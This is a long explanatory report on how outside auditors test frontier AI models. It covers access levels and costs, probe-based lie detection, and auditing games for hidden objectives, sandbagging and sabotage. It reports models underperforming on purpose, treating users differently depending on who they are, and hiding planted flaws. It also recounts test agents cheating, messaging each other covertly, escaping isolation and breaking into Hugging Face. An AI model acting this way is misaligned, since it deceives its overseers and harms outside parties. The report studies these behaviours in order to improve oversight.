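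This argument makes a stronger case against relying on black-box tests than for full white-box access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained models that could underperform on purpose without leaving signs in their outputs or reasoning. Probes detected this better than black-box methods did, but the red team could make the probes raise false alarms. The study suggests that training the sandbagging out of a model may be more practical than detecting it. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on an auditor's own data as grey-box access, so an auditor could do some of this training without seeing every activation.

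The people making the case are also a fairly small group. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo, which specialises in detecting deception by AI and would benefit from the access it asks for. Casper also co-wrote both 2026 classifications. Their papers therefore don't independently confirm one another, though this doesn't make their evidence wrong.

### Same task, different user

In an August 2026 experiment, Transluce tested a related ability that its researchers call user awareness (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, *User awareness in frontier models*). They gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. Claude received each user's name, email address and background through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming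 tool, which normally includes a logged-in user's email address.

There were four tasks, with about 100 items in each version. Claude had to rate its confidence that it would follow its stated choice in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade another answer, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, and its estimate of its chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests about as often with both groups. Invented AI employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer seems to matter as well as the name.

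Some people had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. The researchers repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

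In the main experiment, an AI judge found that the models explicitly mentioned recognising the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). But the researchers could read only a summary of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, because Anthropic doesn't show ordinary users the full text. It might have contained more references, which an auditor could check if the developer let them read it.

This is good evidence that a model can change its behaviour according to who is asking without mentioning it, but weaker evidence that models hide dangerous behaviour from auditors. Most of the tasks measured Claude's opinions and estimates, and the researchers had chosen tasks that showed an effect in a pilot, leaving out others, mostly with more objective answers, that showed none. When the researchers repeated the experiment on another model, GLM-5.2, Askell ranked only 45th for the size of the effect, so an auditor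 could not rely on one list of names for every model.

Zhong and colleagues did all this with the access any paying customer has. Auditors can use the same method by running their tests under several identities, including ordinary ones. This would show whether a model treats those identities differently, but not why, and it would detect only the differences auditors think to test for.

### What auditors can find from outside

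Many harms are visible without deep access. When the UK AI Security Institute asked 17 text models directly whether they were AI, the share of answers that acknowledged it ranged from 8% to 92%. An auditor can see that a chatbot is claiming to be human without reading its activations. Black-box tests also work well for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, because most attackers have only black-box access. But the institute's results also support Casper's worry about the choice of questions, because the wording explained more of the variation than the choice of model did.

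*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and says it lets auditors repeat queries easily, use the same test on models with different designs, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That was a reasonable assumption for a program that scores job applications, but it does not hold if a model can recognise a test and respond differently.

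Chiodo's answer is to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objected that random samples of ordinary use do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Sampling would also require logs of real use, so it is more a form of deeper access than an alternative to it.

The access an audit needs depends on the claim it is checking. A few queries can disprove a claim that a model always admits to being an AI. Checking a claim that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive takes much more access, and no kind of access can yet prove it.

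### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much the auditor still has to take on trust, whereas access levels describe what a developer provides. The costs they give are their own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access to models | Access to the company | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
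| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions and checkpoints, chain-of-thought, logits, a switch for the safety filters | Written statements, organisation chart, limited documents, some key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable | Safety documents, decision records, samples of logs, some training data, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
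| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Training data, any process or decision, all relevant staff and communications | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and deployment settings, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks | Full access for several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

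At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it could also report that it had reproduced some of the company's own tests and confirmed that staff had followed the release procedure. It would need AAL-3 to say that records of computing power ruled out a large undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

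An auditor could have AL3 access to one model for five weeks and still be far from AAL-3, because it would know little about the company's other models. Deep access to a model mainly helps an auditor detect anything hidden in that model. To find out whether the company is hiding something, the auditor needs access to the company's records and staff, and the right to choose what to examine.

Both classifications are based on existing research and expert judgement. Neither measures how many more problems an auditor would find at each level of access, though a few experiments have begun to do so.

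## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. It simulates three kinds of audit and measures how well each works as the auditor's model access, data and computing power vary. Arguments about auditing have mostly concerned access, which developers are reluctant to give. If auditors could make up for limited access with more data or computing power, they and developers would have more options when negotiating.

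### How the experiments work

Goyal and colleagues used a small neural network, called a probe, to stand in for the auditor. The probe uses whatever the auditor can learn about a model to answer the audit question, such as whether a reply is a lie. The researchers trained each probe on cases where they knew the right answer, then tested it on new cases.

The experiments varied three resources: access, data and compute. Access started with the model's output, then added the numbers behind it, such as log-probabilities. Further levels added the activations of hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the model's input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data was the number of queries or recorded replies, and compute was the size of the probe, counted in parameters, or weights.

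For each combination of access ℓ, data n and compute p, the researchers looked for the best score, P(ℓ, n, p), that any of their probe designs could reach. They then drew level curves, which connect combinations with the same score. If a curve connects a point with little access and a lot of data to one with more access and less data, an auditor could replace some access with data and do equally well. If a curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

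The researchers used two measures of success. Mean absolute error (MAE) suits an audit that estimates a number. It is the average distance between the estimates and the true values: MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimate − true value|, where N is the number of estimates. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits an audit that sorts cases into two kinds. For a probe that detects lies, it is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every lie scores higher than every honest reply.

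### Estimating a fairness gap

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applicants to approve or reject. Its fairness gap here is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If it approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, pushing some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. The probes estimated each gap using 4 to 100 queries.

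More access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor can already see. The main difficulty is sampling error, which is typically up to 0.10 when an auditor compares 50 applicants from each group and falls to 0.01 with 5,000 from each.

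### Detecting swapped answers

An auditor also needs to know that the answers it receives are genuine. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that receives one query but reports the model's response to another. They trained 1,500 more small classifiers for this task. For each query, they picked a similar substitute that received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

When the auditor saw only the prediction, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A yes or no does not reveal which input produced it. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Together these brought the AUROC to about 0.69, still far from reliable. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps details that later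 layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly at the higher levels of access.

The access an auditor needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a variant where the researchers did not match the confidence of the two answers, the substitutes had raw scores close to zero, and an auditor needed only the raw score to detect the swaps almost perfectly. A more determined developer could also try to forge the activations, but the experiment did not test this.

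### Trading data for access in lie detection

The third task used four language models with public weights and between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The replies came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest answers. A user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was following an instruction to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. In one example, Llama says that Bishkek is a traditional dish and not a city.

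The table shows the average AUROC across the four models with the largest probe. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | 100 replies | 560 replies | 1,800 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply text | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

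An auditor without log-probabilities could have got the same result by using about three times as much data. A probe with only the text needed 1,800 replies to reach 0.85, while a probe that also had log-probabilities needed 560.

Thirty times as much data did not fully make up for a missing hidden layer. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 replies and one hidden layer. With both the layer and 3,000 replies, it scored 0.98. Compute mattered much less. With 3,000 replies, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035.

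The results behind these averages differed widely between models. On Qwen, 100 replies with a hidden layer scored 0.98, while 3,000 replies without one scored 0.88. On Gemma, both scored 0.93. On Mistral, the 3,000 replies scored higher, at 0.88 against 0.85.

The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor might therefore ask for one layer instead of the whole model. The researchers always added the layer nearest the output first, so its 0.13 includes any gain from information that other layers also contain, and a middle layer might have done just as well by itself.

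The test may also exaggerate the value of hidden layers. The instruction to deceive was part of the model's input when the researchers recorded its activations, so the layers may contain traces of the instruction as well as of the lie. The text-only probe never received that instruction. Its input was also limited to a compressed count of word fragments, without their order. A person could have caught most of the lies from the text alone by looking up the facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city. Each model had only about 450 statements, so the largest datasets mostly added more replies to the same statements. More varied data might have been a better substitute for access.

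### Unfamiliar lies

An auditor rarely knows in advance how a model might lie. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested their probes on kinds of lie absent from the training data. In some, a model falsely denied knowing something or chose a wrong answer because a user had mentioned a harmful purpose. In others, it misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones.

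The results varied widely. Llama's probe scored 0.81 on lies about the model's character but 0.49, about the same as guessing, on deliberately wrong choices. For those choices, it did better with log-probabilities alone (0.57) than with all the hidden layers. More data also lowered scores slightly on average once the probe had access to hidden layers. The probe probably overfit, learning details of the instructed lies that other lies do not share.

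*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also found that deception differs so much between benchmarks that a universal probe is hard to build. Earlier probes had reached AUROCs of 0.96 or more on Llama 3.3, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these probes partly reacted to scenarios about deception, whether or not the model was deceiving anyone.

A probe's high score also does not show that it works better than reading the text. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim measure this with the "black-to-white boost", which is how much better a monitor does when it can see a probe's scores. They found that white-box probes outperformed black-box methods only weakly. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more favourable results from larger probes trained on a large and varied set of statements that models knew to be false. On long tasks carried out by AI agents, the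 best probes beat black-box monitors that cost orders of magnitude more to run. Varied training data may therefore help with unfamiliar lies, although more data of a single kind did not.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had a concealed aim of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes dozens of resulting odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips.

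The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found its hidden aim, while the fourth team, which had only API access, did not. This supports the case for deeper access, but the experiment covered only one model and one team limited to the API. It also does not show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later reused the model to study this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes the tool they built, which translates activations into ordinary text. AI agents with the tool found the cause of the odd behaviour more often than agents using other methods, and could do so without the training data. Access to activations can therefore sometimes replace access to data. However, some of the tool's text is made up, so users have to look for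 recurring themes and check them in other ways.

More computing power also helped. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Goyal and colleagues found that compute helped little in lie detection, but they measured only the size of the probe. They did not test how much running more investigations would help, and auditors often lack the computing power to do so.

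Auditors had a harder time in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They had up to 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging. Using black-box methods and probes, they classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly labelled all three normal models as sandbagging. They then got up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Training on a single worked example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but training sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

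Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported that one person working with an AI agent cleared two harmless models and identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly.

### When black-box methods win

White-box tools did less well in a larger set of games. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent using ordinary chat identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate rose most, to 58.0%, when it was also given a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue.

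No white-box tool did as well. On some of the easier models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread, so a more skilled auditor might benefit more from the same access. The most successful method also requires the developer's cooperation if the developer's service does not let users send raw text to the model.

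*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) examined when looking inside a model adds anything to asking it questions. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models also learned to explain the rule honestly, others learned to explain it falsely, and the rest got no training in explaining it. An AI agent saw 10 decisions and had to predict more.

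When the explanations were honest, asking for them gave 81.8% accuracy, slightly better than the best white-box method at 79.4%. When they were false, the white-box method reached 78.7%, compared with 75.0% from the 10 decisions alone and 73.1% for an agent that also asked for explanations. Only gradient-based methods helped reliably. With three decisions instead of 10 and no honest explanation, the best method's advantage grew to about 10 percentage points. Access therefore helped most when data was scarce, as in Goyal's lie-detection results.

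Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues also proved that a white-box tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the tool gives about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already has. If the auditor's queries and the model's explanations already reveal the rule, I is zero and the tool adds nothing.

White-box tools may also do worse on natural behaviour than on planted flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes and oddities that models had picked up in ordinary training. Gemma, for instance, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether such changes would alter a model's behaviour. None of the three tools that read activations improved its predictions,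 though all three had helped in earlier auditing games.

An auditor with black-box access can try such a change instead of predicting its result. A full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2. Trying changes works less well on a model that recognises tests. The study excluded methods that change a model's activations.

### Applying the results to real audits

All these experiments depend on someone knowing the right answer. Goyal and colleagues needed every level of access, and thousands of labelled cases, to find out how well an auditor would do with less. They say their method is for researchers, whose results could then guide rules for auditors. Their scores are lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so an auditor who fails at one level of access may need a better method instead of more access.

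Two of their three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used a benchmark in which roughly half of the replies were lies. Lies may be much rarer in real use, and AUROC does not show how many false alarms an auditor would face there. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies. If 10 replies in 1,000 are lies, it will flag nine of them along with 99 honest replies, and an auditor will have to check all 108 to find the nine lies.

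Auditing games have a similar problem with realism. Researchers usually plant the flaw with brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation between measures of how realistic such models are and how easily auditors can find the flaw. The study covered only medical models and did not show that realism was the cause. Much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups. Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-wrote the 2025 game, *AuditBench*, the sandbagging study, the work on translating activations, Karvonen's study and the Liars' Bench dataset.

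Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify the combination of access, data and compute for each kind of audit. That seems right for fairness audits, where a developer could reasonably offer more queries instead of its model's internals. For lie detection, however, more queries would have been slightly better than access to a hidden layer on Mistral and much worse on Qwen. An auditor who had never seen inside either model could not have known for which one more queries were the better choice.

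## Why developers limit access and how it can be given securely

Even if experiments showed exactly what access an audit needs, a developer would still have to consider the risks of giving that access. Some are good reasons to refuse a particular request, but many only call for precautions.

### Reasons to refuse some requests

Developers limit access partly because they can't get stolen model weights back. Whoever has the weights can run the model without filters, train away its refusals and pass copies to others. A nonprofit auditor with a few dozen staff is probably easier to break into than a large developer, so hackers working for a government might attack the auditor instead. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a related case. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers,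 and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

This justifies refusing to give an auditor a copy of the model, but not refusing to let the auditor look inside it. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers, run the auditor's tests there and hand over the activations.

Governments sometimes forbid access. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, notes that the American government blocked Anthropic earlier that year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. While such an order is in force, a developer may have to turn away an auditor's foreign staff, however careful they are.

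Companies may also fear lawsuits, since a written finding that a model is dangerous could be used as evidence against a company that released it anyway. But a developer's own test results carry the same risk, so this is as much an argument against testing as against auditors. A more reasonable fear is that an audit will harm other people. *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026) reports that in July 2026, models that the UK AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. A developer could fairly refuse to supply a model for a test like that and offer it on an isolated network instead.

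An auditor with a helpful-only model can get answers that the public version withholds, and a leaked list of working jailbreaks would let other people get those answers too. A developer can reasonably deny such a model to people who lack the expertise to judge its answers or the security to protect them. It has less reason to deny the model to a government institute or a specialist in biological weapons, who may already know much of what the model could reveal.

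### Reasons that call only for precautions

An auditor's staff could remember a developer's trade secrets and take them to a rival, and computer security would not prevent it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry about this with auditors who work inside their offices. Knowing how a company selects its data and trains its models could save a rival a lot of experimenting.

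Developers already accept the risk that employees will take confidential information to a rival. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) mentions a researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies can manage this risk with confidentiality agreements and limits on who sees what, for auditors as well as employees. Auditors may need stricter rules, because one auditor can work for several rivals in the same year.

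If developers withheld everything they consider secret, auditors would also lose some of the most important evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information about a model's risks. For example, a company may keep secret how it scores a model's reasoning text during training, but that scoring affects whether an auditor can trust the text. This overlap also leads to disputes about what auditors may publish.

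Someone can copy a model without breaking in by training another model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this by sending OpenAI's models large numbers of automated queries. Auditors ask for material that could be more useful for copying than ordinary answers, such as raw reasoning text and log-probabilities. But distillation generally takes many answers, and the developer can see how many an auditor requests and on what subjects. It can also forbid the auditor to train on them. Usage caps make copying harder too, but the caps that testers described to Axios prevented thorough evaluations.

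Developers may limit access to protect customers' privacy, since records of real use can contain medical questions, business plans and other things that customers never agreed to show an outsider. Removing names may not be enough, because other details can identify a person. This is a good reason to keep raw records from auditors who don't need them, but not to limit access to the model, safety documents or staff. If an audit does depend on real use, the developer can remove identifying details from a sample and let the auditor read it on company computers. The auditor should set the rule for choosing the sample, because otherwise the developer could leave out the worst cases.

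**Audits take staff time.** The employees who can answer an auditor's questions are often also working to make the model safer, and they are busiest just before a release. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for a single review, and several auditors at once would ask many more. A developer can reduce the burden by keeping documents and earlier answers in one place for all auditors and by holding interviews well before a release. It could also hire people for this work, a small expense for companies that Reuters describes as seeking trillion-dollar valuations.

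### The Access–Risk Matrix

In a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert propose the Access–Risk Matrix, a way to match precautions to access requests. They developed it with 39 experts, including people from developers and auditors. Google supported the project.

The matrix's rows are eight kinds of access, such as querying a model or seeing its training data, and its columns are seven security risks plus "weaponisation", or using a model's abilities to do harm. A risk is rated high if the attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, medium if the access helps but isn't the main way to carry out the attack, and low if the access contributes only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is.

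If an auditor wants to use probes to check whether a model recognises tests, the relevant row is "Model Internals (Read)", which covers reading a model's activations, weights and architecture without changing them. The table below gives this row's ratings and some of the precautions Hurel and colleagues list for each risk.

| Risk | Rating | What could happen | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Someone copies the weights or the design | Protected hardware, no exporting of files, logs of each session, screening of staff, a duty to destroy data |
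| Capability reconstruction | Medium | Someone learns enough about the design to help with other attacks | Access only to what the test requires, review of queries |
| Jailbreaks | Medium | Someone uses the internals to find a way past the safeguards | Time limits, agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Someone uses knowledge of the internals to manipulate the model | Vetting of auditors, access according to clearance, a deadline for reporting dangerous abilities |
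| Accidental exposure | High | Someone leaves a file in badly configured cloud storage | Software that detects leaks, security training, a duty to report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | An attacker gets an auditor's login details | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions, monitoring for unusual activity |

The developer can meet this request by running the probes on its own protected hardware. The auditor supplies the code, reads the activations there and takes away only the probes' scores and agreed notes. The developer logs the session and closes the auditor's account when the work ends. These precautions deal with both high-rated risks while still giving the auditor access to the evidence.

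The matrix gives reading weights and reading activations a single rating in this row, even though a thief could get the whole model by copying the weights but not by copying a few activations. A developer that relied on the rating alone might refuse a fairly safe request to read activations. Hurel and colleagues also mark access that continues after an audit as not applicable to this row, although someone could keep reading a model's internals through an account the developer forgot to close.

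The highest overall risk in the matrix comes from permission to change a model, which includes fine-tuning. Since fine-tuning requires only grey-box access, deeper access isn't always more dangerous. But refusing to allow fine-tuning would deprive auditors of one of their better methods against sandbagging. A developer can let the auditor fine-tune a separate copy that no customer uses, then delete the copy. The main remaining danger is that someone steals the copy after the auditor has removed its safeguards.

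Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples involve customers, employees, contractors or criminals. The LLaMA leak is the only one in which a company lost a model after giving it to outside researchers to study. Companies don't disclose every incident, so the lack of other cases is only weak evidence that auditors are safe. Still, nothing in the paper suggests that auditors are a greater danger than the employees and contractors developers already trust.

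### Secure methods and their costs to auditors

**Working on company premises.** The auditor uses the developer's computers, often in a room or system from which nobody can remove files. This protects weights and documents well. But the auditor may have to rebuild its tools there, and the developer can see which files the auditor opens. If the developer must approve every note before it leaves the building, it can also influence what goes into the report. A rule that lets the developer hold back only specific kinds of information, such as weights and customer records, would limit this problem.

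A developer can stage access by starting with a few trusted people or with limited access, and expanding it later. Anthropic started with a few trusted people for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company lifted some of the model's safeguards for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, while the public got a version with more protection. The main drawback for auditors is lost time. An auditor that has 20 working days with a model, spends 10 on black-box tests and waits five for approval to go deeper has only five left for the deeper work. The developer could avoid the delay by approving every stage before the audit starts.

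**Observation by company staff.** Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed having their employees watch embedded evaluators at work. An observer might notice an auditor copying a secret, but would also learn what the auditors suspect before they have gathered their evidence. Employees being interviewed may also be less willing to criticise their company in front of a colleague. A log of the auditor's computer use would catch much of the same copying, and only the security team would need to read it. If a developer insists on observers, the observers should at least stay out of interviews.

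**Bans on serving two developers at once** were also under discussion, according to Reuters. A ban would prevent an auditor from learning one company's plans while advising a rival. However, an auditor who moved to the rival a year later would still remember methods that remain in use, so the ban mainly protects secrets that soon go out of date. It would also be hard to staff in a field with so few people, since it doubled the number of auditors needed in the earlier staffing example.

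Auditors, like developers, have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the questions in a test, it can train its next model on them, which makes the test useless. In 2025 Ben Bucknall and colleagues called the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy" and argued that current ways of giving access don't solve it, especially for auditors. They looked for solutions in cryptography and special hardware.

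One kind of hardware is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides its data even from the machine's owner. An audit could use one as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a testing program, and both inspect its code.
2. The hardware produces a signed statement of which program it is running, so that neither side can swap in another.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the questions, both in encrypted form.
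4. The program runs the test, releases only the results that both sides agreed to share, and deletes everything else.

The auditor must also confirm that it tested the right model. The program can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The auditor can then compare it with a fingerprint of the model that customers use. Some cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted data without special hardware, but they are far too slow for most tests of a large model.

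Neither method lets the auditor explore freely. A program that released only final scores might have counted Claude Opus 4.6's cheating, which METR caught, as success. These methods therefore suit repeated tests with a clear score better than open-ended investigation, which still requires people to read what the model did.

### How voluntary access gives developers leverage

Lawrence Chan told Axios that auditors must stay on companies' "good side". That pressure exists even if nobody makes a threat. After a critical review, a developer can give the auditor less time with its next model, answer fewer questions or choose another firm. The developer can usually cite security or staff time as the reason, and the auditor will struggle to prove otherwise. An auditor that expects this may soften its criticism.

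Auditors have some power over developers, because praise from an auditor that never criticises anyone is worth little to them. METR found fault with Anthropic's reasoning several times in 2026 and still received access for further reviews. But METR is well known and doesn't accept money from AI companies. A new firm whose only client is one developer would take a much greater risk by criticising it.

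Anthropic's dealings with the UK AI Security Institute show how easily voluntary access can end. In early September 2026, the company released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute for testing. Jones reports that this was the first time it had bypassed the institute before a release. The closest thing to an explanation was the company's statement in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access to others. On September 9, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised "wide-ranging access" to a different institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

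Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to models the companies launched on September 22, including Claude Opus 5.5. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", and that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, according to Stan.

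If the policy was already in force in early September, it would explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. But Jones reports that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model around the same time. American officials may have finished with Astra first, or treated the two companies differently. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic was following a government request or made the decision itself.

The American government had dropped its request by October 12, when Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). If a well-funded government institute can lose access within weeks, a small nonprofit has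 even less reason to count on keeping its access.

### Researchers without a contract

Many people, including academics, journalists and hobbyists, study AI models through ordinary accounts. They don't need the developer's permission, but they have no protection if the developer objects. To test safeguards, a researcher may have to send the same kinds of request as someone trying to misuse the model. The developer might close the account, which would end the study, or claim that the researcher broke its terms of service or the law. Some researchers may therefore avoid such work or keep quiet about what they find.

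In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer these researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against people who test its models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical one, it would protect them from having their accounts suspended for that research. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue could still stop their work by suspending their accounts.

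Companies have good reason not to exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, since criminals would make the same claim. A university or another independent body could vouch for researchers in advance, and companies could let people appeal if their accounts were closed by mistake. The promise of protection would also be more reliable if the company were not the only judge of good faith, because a company that decided alone could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

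Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts between developers and auditors include safe harbour. That would help auditors who have already negotiated access, but people without a contract would need a public promise that covers anyone who meets its conditions.

Even with a safe harbour, an ordinary account limits what a researcher can learn. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, and gives worse answers about building advanced AI. A researcher could test how well those restrictions work, but not what the model could do without them.

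## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study what the agents had done, at first for only two days. The researchers' work gives some idea of how much outsiders can establish under tight limits.

### What happened in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. ExploitGym's designers estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and, between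 July 11 and 13, broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until July 20.

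### The terms of the review

METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published their report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms they worked under.

| Term | Details |
|---|---|
| People | Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, on contract to METR |
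| Time | Two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six over three visits |
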